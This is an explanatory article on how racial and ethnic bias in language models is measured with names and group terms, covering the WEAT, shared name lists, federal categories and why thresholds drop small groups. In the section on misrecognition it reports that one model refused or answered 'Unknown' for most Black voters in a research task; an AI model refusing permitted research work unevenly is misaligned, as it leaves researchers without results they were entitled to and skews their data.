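# Racial and ethnic bias tests for language models: names, group terms and the groups left out

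## What do name tests and group-term tests measure?

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large collection of text and uses them to process or produce language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Because people wrote the text, the patterns include some of their prejudices. To measure how far a model reproduces racial or ethnic prejudice, researchers usually change the ethnicity of someone in a text, keep everything else the same and compare the model's outputs.

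Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much to offer for a used bicycle sold by a man named Logan Becker. A researcher then sends the same question with the name changed to Jamal Washington. The two questions form a counterfactual pair, meaning two texts that are identical except for the name or group term. Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024), an interview with the law professor Julian Nyarko, reports that ChatGPT-4 suggested about $150 when the seller had a White-sounding name and $75 when he had a Black-sounding one.

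The researcher could have replaced the names with "a European American man" in one question and "an African American man" in the other. That would be a group-term test, which states ethnicity outright. The version with Logan and Jamal is a name-based test, which signals ethnicity through a first name, a surname or both.

A name-based test measures how a model's output changes with a name that readers tend to link to a group, and a group-term test measures how it changes with a group label. Neither measures how the model treats people of a given ethnicity. A Black man named Logan Becker would count as White in a name-based test, and a group-term test would not cover him unless somebody mentioned his ethnicity. The two kinds of test can also give conflicting results for the same model.

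### Where the names came from

The name method is older than language models. Researchers in Britain were studying discrimination with written job applications by about 1970, and the best-known American experiment of this sort supplied many of the names that language-model researchers still use. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. They usually sent each employer four, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly gave one résumé of each quality an African American-sounding name and gave the other two White-sounding names. Then they counted the calls and e-mails inviting applicants to interviews.

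Half of the 4,870 résumés had White names and half had African American names. The callback rate was 9.65 percent for White names and 6.45 percent for African American names, so an applicant would need to send about 10 résumés with a White name to get one callback, or about 15 with an African American name. Because the study assigned names at random, differences in qualifications cannot explain the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a White name increased callbacks as much as about eight extra years of work experience. Better credentials raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 percent for White names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 percent for African American names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

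To choose the names, the two economists searched birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 for names far more frequent in one group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago to guess a person's race from each name, with 30 respondents per name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African American in the birth records, because many respondents did not associate them with African Americans. They wrote that, strictly, the experiment measures the effect of a name's "racial soundingness". Some employers may not have noticed the names, and many African Americans have names that don't signal their race.

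Psychologists had meanwhile built a different test around names. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, in which a volunteer sorts words as fast as possible with two keys. The race version has five steps:

1. The volunteer presses the left key for names that Americans recognize as Black (Latonya, Ebony) and the right key for names they recognize as White (Heather, Katie).
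2. The volunteer presses left for pleasant words (lucky, honor) and right for unpleasant ones (poison, grief).
3. Both tasks run together, so Black names and pleasant words share the left key.
4. The names switch sides.
5. Both tasks run together again, and now White names share a key with pleasant words.

If the volunteer is quicker in step 5 than in step 3, the psychologists infer a stronger association between White names and pleasantness. They hoped to detect attitudes that people would deny on a questionnaire. They ran this version on White students who described themselves as unprejudiced, and the students were generally quicker when White names were paired with pleasant words.

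### How the WEAT turns names into a score

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) brought both sets of names into language-model research by testing word vectors instead of volunteers. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word. A program derives the list by counting which other words occur within ten words of it across a very large body of text. Words that appear near the same words get similar lists. "Violin" and "cello" both occur near "orchestra" and "played", so their lists are more alike than those for "violin" and "cockroach". The paper used ready-made vectors of 300 numbers each, which the makers of a system named GloVe had produced from about 840 billion words of web text.

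You can picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way, regardless of their length. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, needs four word sets, a word set being the list of words that stands for one group or one concept. Two are target sets, X and Y, which stand for the groups under comparison. The other two are attribute sets, A and B, for instance pleasant and unpleasant words. The first step gives every target word *w* an association score:

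s(w, A, B) = [average of cos(w, a) over all a in A] − [average of cos(w, b) over all b in B]

A positive score means that the word lies closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. The second step compares the two groups and yields the effect size:

d = [average of s over X − average of s over Y] ÷ [standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y]

The standard deviation is a measure of how widely the scores spread around their common average. Here is the calculation with two names per group, two attribute words on each side and invented similarities:

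| Name | joy | love | agony | failure | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Greg | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12 |
| Lakisha | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08 |
| Jamal | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.22 − 0.22 = 0.00 |

Emily and Greg average 0.16, Lakisha and Jamal 0.04, so the gap is 0.12. The average of all four scores is 0.10, and the scores differ from it by 0.10, 0.02, −0.02 and −0.10. Square those differences, average the squares and take the root, and the standard deviation comes to about 0.072. The effect size is 0.12 ÷ 0.072, or about 1.66. (Some software divides the squares by one less than the number of words, which would give 1.44 here. The discrepancy fades with longer lists.)

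By the usual convention in psychology, an effect size of 0.8 is already large, but 1.66 needs careful interpretation because it doesn't depend on the absolute size of the gap. If every similarity in the table were divided by ten, the gap would shrink to 0.012, but the effect size would stay at 1.66 because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. The effect size measures how cleanly the two lists of names separate, not whether the gap is big enough to matter when somebody uses the model. Its maximum is 2.0, according to *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft of the same work. It would reach 2.0 if Emily and Greg had the same score and Lakisha and Jamal shared a different one, because the standard deviation would then be exactly half the gap.

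The gap could still be due to chance. The WEAT checks for this by reshuffling the names between the groups in every possible way and counting how often a reshuffled gap is as large as the real one. Four names can be split into two pairs in only six ways, and here the real split gives the largest gap of the six. That would happen by chance one time in six, so it is weak evidence. Longer lists fix this because they can be split in many more ways.

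Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.41 in favor of European American names, using 32 names per group, 25 pleasant words and 25 unpleasant ones. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million tries. The names came from the IAT, with some removed because they were too rare in the web text. With the names from the job-application experiment, 16 per group, the effect size was 1.50 using the same pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 using a shorter, more recent list.

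Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the WEAT's 1.41 with the 1.17 that the IAT had produced with 26 volunteers and concluding that the vectors are more prejudiced than the people. The "subjects" of a WEAT are words, so its spread comes from differences between names, while the spread in the IAT comes from differences between people. The link to hiring is even less direct. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used nearness to pleasant words as a stand-in for an invitation to interview, and no employer or hiring program took part in that test.

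### Sentences, probabilities and chatbot answers

GloVe assigns a word one vector for all its uses. Later models compute a new vector each time the word appears, so a researcher has to supply a sentence. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, compared four methods that adapt the WEAT to such models, using both names and group terms. Two of the methods put each word into a bland template ("This is Lakisha"). One then compares the vectors for the whole sentences, and the other compares the vectors for the words alone. The third samples real sentences that contain the word, in this case from Reddit, and computes a range of effect sizes. The fourth blanks out a word in a sentence and, instead of using vectors, measures the probability that the model assigns to each group's word in the gap. Testing a chatbot is simpler, because the researcher can send both prompts in a counterfactual pair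 and compare the replies, such as a price, a hiring recommendation or a rating out of ten.

Small details of these procedures can change the result. When Husse and Spitz repeated the European American and African American name test with whole-sentence vectors from the ELMo model, they got an effect size of 0.37. The original researchers had reported −0.38, an effect in the opposite direction. Husse and Spitz traced the differences in the ELMo results to a coding error in the original program, which had fetched vectors for characters instead of words.

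The wording of a chatbot question matters as much. Nyarko told Stanford HAI that earlier studies had mostly asked yes-or-no questions about hiring and got mixed results, while open-ended questions about amounts and probabilities showed clearer gaps. Nyarko, Amit Haim and Alejandro Salinas tested several models with 42 question templates. They found gaps in most areas, but none between Black and White names when they asked who would win a chess match. The gap in car prices disappeared once the question included a reference value for the car. So a model can pass one version of a name-based test and fail another that uses the same names. The dollar figures apply to models from early 2024.

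### Race, ethnicity and the official categories

"Race", "ethnicity" and "national origin" overlap in everyday speech, and bias tests often don't separate them. Race usually means one of a few broad groups that a society defines by ancestry and appearance. Ethnicity refers to shared culture, language or descent, and national origin refers to the country a person or their ancestors came from. An American whose Japanese grandparents settled in Peru might be Asian by race, Latino by ethnicity and Peruvian by national origin, and her surname would show only part of this.

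The boundaries between the three also change over time. Jensen and Jones, in *Measuring the Racial and Ethnic Composition and Diversity of the United States*, note that the 1930 US census listed "Mexican" as a race. From 1980, the full census had a separate question on Hispanic origin, which it treated as ethnicity.

American researchers mostly take their groups from the federal standard. The Office of Management and Budget's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* has seven minimum categories:

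- White
- Black or African American
- Asian
- Hispanic or Latino
- American Indian or Alaska Native
- Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander
- Middle Eastern or North African

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, describes its racial and ethnic categories as socio-political constructs, not as biological or genetic groups. The current list comes from *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), which replaced the separate questions on race and Hispanic origin with a single question that allows several answers. It also moved Middle Eastern or North African out of the White category and into its own, so a Lebanese American who counted as White under the old standard now counts as Middle Eastern or North African.

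The revised standard was still in force in late 2026, but agencies are adopting it slowly. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that it remained in effect and postponed two deadlines. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) then gave agencies another year, until March 28, 2027, to submit their plans. Agencies have until September 28, 2029 to bring their data collections into compliance, according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. Until then, researchers using federal data may still find Middle Eastern Americans counted as "White".

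NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration wants the 2030 census to stop asking about race and ethnicity. Every census since 1790 has asked about them. Public comment on the proposed rule, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), closed on October 14, and the rule was still a proposal in late 2026. It would not abolish the seven categories, since the federal standard has never required agencies to collect the data. But it could make name lists harder to build, because researchers need records that pair names with race, and the census is one source of them.

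The WEAT compares only two groups at a time, and its effect size is a difference between those two. The seven categories make 21 possible pairs, but all three race tests that Caliskan and colleagues ran cover the same one, Black and White. An effect size of zero on that pair would not show that a model treats Native American or Middle Eastern names fairly, because the tests included no such names. Exclusion is the absence of a group from a dataset's word sets, so that the test gives no information about that group. The Chicago survey in the job-application experiment had a similar gap, because respondents could answer only "White", "African-American", "Other" or "Cannot Tell", and every remaining group fell under "Other".

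Even a group with its own category, such as the federal category "Asian", can include subgroups that differ. In another of their 1998 experiments, Greenwald and colleagues gave Korean American and Japanese American volunteers a test that compared Korean with Japanese, and the two groups' associations ran in opposite directions. A test that puts Korean and Japanese names into one Asian word set cannot detect a difference between them, and one that uses only Japanese names gives no evidence about Koreans.

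## Which ethnic groups appear in the name lists?

Most name lists used to test language models cover two groups, Black and White Americans. A few add Hispanic and Asian names. The broadest list, GlobalBias, has names for 20 ethnicities from around the world, but none that stand for African Americans. None of the 12 lists compared here has a separate word set for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders.

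The lists also share many names because researchers often copy them from earlier studies. Lakisha, one of the names in the Boston and Chicago job-application experiment, appears in at least six lists published since.

### The lists behind the WEAT

Husse and Spitz reprint the word sets of the original WEAT and of several tests that other researchers modeled on it. The race test, which they label C3, has 32 European American names (Adam, Brad, Emily, Megan) and 32 African American names (Darnell, Tyrone, Latoya, Ebony). Caliskan and colleagues got their effect size of 1.41 with this list. The European American set has 17 men's names and 15 women's names, and the African American set has 19 and 13, so gender could account for a little of the difference between the two sets.

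The gender test, C6, checks whether men's names lie closer to career words and women's names closer to family words. It uses eight men's names (John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff, Bill) and eight women's names (Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann, Donna). Husse and Spitz note that the names are mostly European American. Greg and Paul also appear in C3, where they represent European Americans rather than men.

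In 2019, Tan and Celis published another gender test, which uses occupations such as mechanic and nurse as its attribute words. It has 26 names per gender, half of them European American and half African American. Seven of its 13 European American men's names are the first seven men's names in C6.

Husse and Spitz write that "there is an exclusion of minority groups, e.g., Asian Americans" in these two gender tests. The remark is in an appendix, and they do not extend it to C3, which leaves out the same groups. But the omission is easier to miss in a gender test, because readers may apply the result to men and women in general, whereas C3 is described as a comparison of two named groups. If a model links Amy, Joan and Lisa with family, that is evidence of how it treats women with names like theirs, but not of whether it treats women named Mei or Guadalupe the same way.

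These lists spread quickly. The original publications of all four methods that Husse and Spitz compared used both C3 and C6, though one changed C3 substantially. Kurita and colleagues (2019), who devised the method based on word probabilities, replaced C3's 64 names with the words "white" and "black" because the model gave the original words very low probabilities. Their version still compared only two groups.

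### How names pass from one list to the next

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 short sentences for testing programs that rate the emotion in a text. A fair program should give "The conversation with Ebony was heartbreaking" the same sadness score when Amanda replaces Ebony. The corpus has 40 names, ten for each combination of race and gender, and all 40 are in C3. Another 20 phrases, such as "my daughter" and "this man", signal gender but not race. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used these sentences to test 219 systems, all with names from C3's two groups.

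Guo and Caliskan (2021) compared European American men with African American women, using 12 names for each. Nineteen of the 24 names are in C3, and the other five (Geoffrey, Neil, Aisha, Keisha and Tamika) are from the job-application experiment. Their lists have no names for White women or Black men, so a difference between the two sets could come from race, gender or the combination.

Researchers copy names from sources that sometimes conflict, so a name can represent Black Americans in one study after failing the selection test of another. Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped Jerome and Maurice after their Chicago survey. But Jerome is in C3, which took its names from the IAT, and from there it entered the Equity Evaluation Corpus. Maurice appeared in another list in 2022. These inclusions need not be mistakes, since associations with a name vary between places and decades.

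The 2022 list comes from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, in which Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 invented job applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They sent about 17 times as many as Bertrand and Mullainathan but covered the same two groups. When the economists published a follow-up, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), the sociologist Lincoln Quillian pointed out that the research did not include other underrepresented races, according to HR Brew's *Assumed white job applicants receive 9.5% more interview offers on average* (2024).

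*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) prints the names it reuses to test ten language models as hiring screeners. The list has 19 first names for each combination of race and gender, and 26 surnames for each race. Any first name can be paired with any surname of the same race, which gives 494 full names for Black women, for example. The first names build on Bertrand and Mullainathan's list, with additions from speeding-ticket records, and the surnames come from the 2010 census. Only 18 of the 76 first names are in C3, so this list is much less of a copy of C3 than the Equity Evaluation Corpus is.

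In the hiring test, a model reads a job advertisement and two applicant profiles and picks one applicant to interview. One applicant gets a name from the list, while the other gets a first name and a surname drawn at random from government records. In one published example, Tanisha Chatman competes with Howard Cardona, whose surname is common among Hispanic Americans. Names from other groups can therefore occur in the prompts, but only as competitors. Bone and colleagues do not measure how the models treat Cardona compared with anyone else.

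Because of the list's origin, its names also suit older applicants better than younger ones. Bone and colleagues give the same names to applicants aged 22 to 35 and 45 to 58. Names such as Lakisha and Greg entered these experiments from birth certificates dated 1974 to 1979, and the babies on those certificates were about 46 to 52 in 2026.

A new way of choosing names does not necessarily add new groups. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025), the study of chatbot advice that Nyarko described to Stanford HAI, used surveys by the sociologist Michael Gaddis of how Americans perceive names. The researchers took the 40 first names that respondents linked most consistently to the expected race, and added the surname Washington for Black people and Becker for White people. They left out Denzel Washington so that a model wouldn't take him for the actor. Fourteen of their names, including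 one surname, were already in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment.

When tests share names, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Tyrone, for example, is in C3, the occupation test and the list of Kline and colleagues. If a model has an odd association with Tyrone, perhaps because of one well-known fictional character, it could affect all three results.

### Lists with more than two groups

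Research on stereotypes in language models has mostly covered African American and White groups, or a subset of the US census groups, often with Middle Eastern added, according to Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* They built GlobalBias to widen the range. It has 400 first names, ten for each gender in each of 20 ethnicities:

- **Europe:** Baltic, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hungarian, Italian, Nordic, Slav
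- **Asia and the Middle East:** Arab, Chinese, Indian, Israeli, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Turkish
- **Elsewhere:** African, Hispanic

The names come from a database of more than two million names, gathered in a Western academic setting and labeled by ethnicity and gender. None of the 20 ethnicities corresponds to African Americans. When Siddique and colleagues checked their method against an earlier survey of American stereotypes, they had to drop the African American category, one of the survey's five racial categories, because no names matched it. To fit the remaining four, they merged 14 of their ethnicities and left out the other six.

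The largest source of names is a dictionary rather than a test, which Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023) compiled from the voter records of six southern states that ask people for their race when they register. For each of about 136,000 first names, it gives name-ethnicity probabilities, the shares of people with that name in a reference population who are White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Other. A researcher could use it to pick names for the first four groups, but "Other" combines Native Americans with everyone else who does not fit those groups.

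In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) took the 500 most popular names for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s from Social Security records, then asked models which of two names fits a sentence better. To study race, they scored each name only by how White it is. They credit these scores to the dictionary of Rosenman and colleagues in the methods section, but to the dataset of a different study in the results section.

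BOLD (Dhamala et al., 2021) uses real people instead of a fixed list of names. It gives a model the opening of a Wikipedia sentence about someone and has the model finish it. The people belong to four groups: African Americans, European Americans, Asian Americans, and Hispanic and Latino Americans. BOLD has no counterfactual pairs, in which only the name changes, because real people also differ in profession, fame and much else.

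The newest list belongs to a medical test. In November 2026 Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked models to rate patients' pain and choose a painkiller. In one version of the test, only the name signaled the patient's race and sex. There were two full names for each combination:

| Sex | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
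| Men | Greg Baker, Todd Walsh | Jamal Washington, DeShawn Jefferson | Jose Hernandez, Luis Garcia | Wei Zhang, Hiroshi Tanaka |
| Women | Emily Walsh, Allison Baker | Lakisha Washington, Tamika Jefferson | Maria Hernandez, Guadalupe Garcia | Mei Chen, Yuki Tanaka |

The White and Black names follow Bertrand and Mullainathan. Young and Matthews had no equally established list of Hispanic and Asian names to copy, so they chose names they considered common in each group. They did not check how other people perceive these names. The evidence that a name signals its group is therefore weaker for the Hispanic and Asian names, which most earlier lists left out.

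They also ran 50 cases from Q-Pain, an older set of medical cases with a longer list of names for the same four groups. Its ten first names for each combination of race and gender come from a dataset of first names and demographics by the economist Konstantinos Tzioumis.

Here are the 12 lists in order of publication. "Middle Eastern" is short for the federal category Middle Eastern or North African.

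| List | Year | Source | Groups | Names per group | Groups with no word set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT race test (C3) | 2017 | Caliskan and colleagues | African American, European American | 32 | All other federal categories |
| WEAT gender test (C6) | 2017 | Caliskan and colleagues | Men, women (mostly European American names) | 8 per gender | All minority groups |
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | 2018 | Kiritchenko and Mohammad | African American, European American | 20 | All other federal categories |
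| Occupation test | 2019 | Tan and Celis | Men, women (half African American, half European American) | 26 per gender | All other federal categories |
| Race-and-gender test | 2021 | Guo and Caliskan | African American women, European American men | 12 | All other federal categories, plus Black men and White women |
| BOLD | 2021 | Dhamala and colleagues | African, Asian, European, and Hispanic and Latino American | Varies (real people) | Native American, Pacific Islander, Middle Eastern |
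| Q-Pain | 2021 | Described by Young and Matthews | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian | 20 | Native American, Pacific Islander, Middle Eastern |
| Job-application names | 2022 | Kline and colleagues | Black, White | 38 first names, 26 surnames | All other federal categories |
| Voter-record dictionary | 2023 | Rosenman and colleagues | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Other | About 136,000 first names in all | Native American, Pacific Islander, Middle Eastern |
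| GlobalBias | 2024 | Siddique and colleagues | 20 ethnicities | 20 | African American, Native American, Pacific Islander |
| Chatbot-advice names | 2025 | Salinas and colleagues | Black, White | 40 first names in all, 1 surname per group | All other federal categories |
| Pain-rating names | 2026 | Young and Matthews | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian | 4 | Native American, Pacific Islander, Middle Eastern |

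### Absent, scarce and merged groups

A test produces no result for a group missing from its name list, however many questions the model is asked. No list in the table includes Native Americans or Pacific Islanders. Only GlobalBias has separate sets of Middle Eastern names, which are Arab, Israeli and Turkish. A list with more groups doesn't always include every group in a shorter one. GlobalBias lacks African American names and C3 lacks Arab names, so neither can be used to compare the two groups.

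A list can also include a group but have too few names to represent it. Husse and Spitz, following Caliskan and colleagues, set the minimum for a WEAT word set at eight words, which C6 only just reaches. A minimum is useful because larger sets give the reshuffling check more possible splits. The four names in the earlier worked example could be split in only six ways, but two sets of four names can be split in 70 ways and two sets of eight in 12,870.

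Chatbot tests partly get around this by asking about each name many times. Young and Matthews had each model assess six cases five times per name, so each model gave 30 answers about Wei Zhang. Those answers show fairly well how the model treats Wei Zhang, but not whether it would treat other Chinese men the same way. Q-Pain depends less on any single name because it uses ten per combination, though each name then appears in only five cases.

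Merging is harder to notice because the results carry a label that includes the missing groups. In the pain test, the "Asian" names are two Chinese and two Japanese names, with none for Indian, Filipino, Vietnamese or Korean Americans. Young and Matthews warn that with a single name per group, nobody can tell an effect of the particular name from an effect of the group. Their own list has one Chinese man's name and one Japanese man's name, so it has the same problem if either group is analyzed separately.

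Half of the 20 ethnicities in GlobalBias are European, while a single "African" label covers a whole continent. A test using GlobalBias could therefore show that a model treats Dutch names differently from German ones, but not that it treats Nigerian names differently from Ethiopian ones.

The score that Bhetwal and colleagues use merges the most groups. A name that few White people have gets a low score whether most people with that name are Black, Hispanic or Asian. If a model avoids low-scoring names, the score cannot show which of these groups the model disfavors, or how strongly.

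Even lists with only two groups combine different ethnic groups under one label. The Black surnames that Kline and colleagues use include Washington and Jefferson, along with Francois, Jean, Louis and Pierre, which are common among Haitian Americans. Their White surnames are largely German and Scandinavian, and several, such as Stoltzfus and Yoder, are typical of Amish and Mennonite families. None is Italian or Polish, so a result for "White names" from this list is based on a rather narrow part of White America.

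Researchers can sometimes separate groups that were combined without collecting new names. GlobalBias keeps all 20 labels, so anyone can redo a combined analysis with the groups separated. Researchers could also replace the whiteness score with the dictionary's separate probabilities for Black, Hispanic and Asian people. But nobody can extract a Native American word set from the dictionary's "Other" category, because the published figures don't show who is in it. Building that set would require records that list Native Americans separately and include enough of them with distinctive names.

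## Why do some groups' names drop out when a list is built?

Researchers seldom set out to exclude a group. They start from records of real people and keep the names that meet certain requirements, and most requirements remove more names from some groups than from others. There are up to five steps:

1. Find records that pair names with race or ethnicity.
2. Keep names that belong mostly to one group.
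3. Drop rare names, and then any group with too few names left.
4. Keep names that are clearly men's or clearly women's.
5. Drop names that are missing from the language model's vocabulary.

Each step has a sensible purpose. A name that every group shares is a poor signal of ethnicity, and a model may react oddly to a rare name simply because it has rarely processed it. But these steps can remove all of a small group's names, even when its members are in the records.

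### The categories in the records

In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) wanted to estimate the race of characters in chatbot-written stories, using all seven federal categories. About 91 percent of the stories gave characters only a first name, and the Census Bureau publishes racial data only for surnames, so they used Florida's voter registration records, which cover 27.4 million people and 447,170 different first names.

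Florida's records have only five of the seven categories. They count Middle Eastern voters as White and group Pacific Islanders with Asians, although federal standards have separated Pacific Islanders from Asians since 1997 (Quint and Kaholokula, 2024, *Now That We Are Disaggregating Race and Ethnicity Data*). Shieh and colleagues still considered Florida the best source available. An alternative dataset of mortgage applicants was 82 percent White and only 4 percent Black, and the voter-record dictionary does not list Native Americans separately.

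To fill the two gaps, Shieh and colleagues used Wikipedia to collect names of people from Middle Eastern and Pacific Island countries. This gave them some names for both groups, but people with Wikipedia pages are not a representative sample of Americans with roots in those countries. The researchers warn that Wikipedia probably has too many Anglicized names, and that country of origin is not the same as race.

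### The probability threshold

Researchers can use records to calculate each name's name-ethnicity probability. They commonly keep only names above a threshold such as 75, 80 or 90 percent. Names from small groups are much less likely to pass it than names from large groups, even when they are equally distinctive.

Suppose 2 percent of a group's members have a certain name, compared with 0.1 percent of everyone else. The name is 20 times as common inside the group as outside it. If the group makes up 1 percent of a population of one million, 200 of its 10,000 members have the name, but so do 990 of the 990,000 people outside the group. The name-ethnicity probability is the share of people with the name who belong to the group, which here is 200 of 1,190, or only about 17 percent.

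Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a group of any size. It combines the strength of a clue, here the name, with how common the group was to begin with. Let *q* be the group's share of the population, and let *r* be how many times as common the name is inside the group as outside it:

name-ethnicity probability = (r × q) ÷ (r × q + 1 − q)

The table keeps *r* at 20 and varies only the group's size. The last column shows how large *r* would have to be for the name to reach 80 percent.

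| Group's share of the population | People with the name in the group | People with the name outside it | Name-ethnicity probability | *r* needed for 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 200 | 990 | 17 percent | 396 |
| 13 percent | 2,600 | 870 | 75 percent | 27 |
| 60 percent | 12,000 | 400 | 97 percent | 2.7 |

The 13 percent row is close to Black Americans' share of the population, and the 60 percent row is close to White Americans' share. A White name passes if it is about three times as common among White people as among others. For a group that makes up roughly 1 percent of the population, as Native Americans do, a name has to be about 400 times as common within the group as outside it.

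*Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) tested software that removes people's names from customer-service messages to protect privacy. Its largest source of names was the mortgage dataset that also supplied Q-Pain's first names. The researchers kept a name if more than 75 percent of the people with it belonged to one group. Native American and multiracial people made up about 1 percent of the applicants, and no name met the threshold for either category, so the researchers left both out of that part of the study. They found the highest error rates for names associated with Black people and with Asians and Pacific Islanders, but the mortgage data can't show whether the software does even worse on Native American names.

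Only 21 Black names passed, partly because the mortgage data undercounts Black people. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, calculated that Black people make up 12.4 percent of the census surname data but only 4.2 percent of the mortgage data. For 75 percent of the people with a given name to be Black, the name has to be about 21 times as common among Black people as among others in records with the census share, and about 68 times as common in the mortgage records. Undercounting a group therefore makes its names look less distinctive than they are. Researchers can correct for this by scaling each group's counts to match the census, as Kozlowski and colleagues did in one version of their analysis.

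Whether a group's names stay on a list depends on how distinctive they are, as well as on the group's size. Asians are 5 percent of the census surname data, yet Kozlowski and colleagues found that thresholds between 90 and 96 percent keep too many Asian people relative to other groups. Black people are more numerous but are underrepresented at every threshold. This is because many Asian surnames are rare among other Americans, while Black and White Americans share many surnames. Slaveholders imposed names on the people they enslaved, and many families kept those names in the hope of finding relatives who had been sold away.

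A few surnames are exceptions, such as Washington, since 91.6 percent of people with that name are Black. Among people named Lee, 43.8 percent are Asian, 37.3 percent are White and 16.9 percent are Black. By Bayes' rule, the name is about 15 times as common among Asian Americans as among other Americans. But an Asian name list with even a 50 percent threshold would leave it out, although about 300,000 Asian Americans had the surname in 2010.

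Native Americans face both obstacles, a small population and names shared with other groups. Settler societies such as the United States, Canada and Australia forced Indigenous people to take Western names, as Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) recount in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*. If a name is equally common among Native Americans and everyone else, *r* is 1, and the name-ethnicity probability is the group's share of the population, about 1 percent.

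Lowering the threshold would let in more names, but these would indicate race less reliably. Kozlowski and colleagues looked up 300 scientists online to check the race assigned to them from name data. The labels for Asian scientists were reliable at every threshold. Many of the labels for Black scientists were wrong or uncertain when the probability was between 70 and 79 percent, but they were more reliable above 90 percent.

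Researchers can also choose names by *r* itself, which does not depend on the group's size. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose their names in roughly this way. If a group makes up 1 percent of the population, a name 100 times as common in the group as outside it would rank high on such a list, although only about half of the people with that name would belong to the group. The researcher would then need a survey, like the one in Chicago, to check whether people link the name to the group.

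Kozlowski and colleagues recommend dropping thresholds and counting each person as a fraction of every group, so someone named Lee would count as 0.438 of an Asian person. Shieh and colleagues used this method for their chatbot stories. It works well for estimating how many people in a large collection belong to each group, but it doesn't help much with a name-based test, because a counterfactual pair needs a single name that readers connect with one group.

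### How often names point to the wrong group

Programs that predict a person's race from their name rely on the same kind of data as name lists, so their mistakes show which groups are hard to represent with names. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals and compared the answers of 19,924 scholars with the predictions of four such programs.

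The best program mislabeled 14 percent of the scholars overall, but its error rate varied widely by group. The rate was below 10 percent for White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars, and between 55 and 80 percent for scholars who were Black, Middle Eastern, Filipino or "Other". Gautam and colleagues give a range of 55 to 75 percent for the first three of those groups. Lockhart and colleagues counted partly correct guesses as correct, which lowers these error rates.

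The causes probably differ by group. For Black scholars, the main problem is that their names overlap with White names. Many Filipinos have Spanish surnames such as Santos and Reyes because Spain ruled the Philippines for more than three centuries, so a program can easily misclassify them as Hispanic. The program could not classify anyone as Middle Eastern because the census surname data have no such category. The Middle Eastern scholars it classified correctly had presumably also identified as White or as another group it could assign.

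Social scientists are an unusual population, but a newer study of ordinary voters also found large errors. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested several programs and three language models on voters in North Carolina, who can state their race when they register. A program that used only surnames labeled 82 percent of Black voters as White. When it also used the voter's neighborhood, it labeled 63 percent of Black voters correctly. No program or model could return "American Indian" as an answer, so the researchers left about 500 American Indian voters out of the main accuracy scores.

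Language models may not close these gaps. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three, refused or answered "Unknown" for 75 percent of Black voters, compared with 18 percent of Hispanic voters. A researcher who used its answers to build a name list would lose a much larger share of the Black voters' names than of the Hispanic voters' names.

Lockhart and colleagues recommend guessing race from names only for subgroups where the guesses are accurate and consistent. This is sound advice for labeling real people, because a wrong label may harm them. But if list builders follow the same rule, they will keep the White, Chinese and Korean names and drop the Filipino and Middle Eastern ones. The remaining names would be clear signals, but for fewer groups.

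### Minimum numbers

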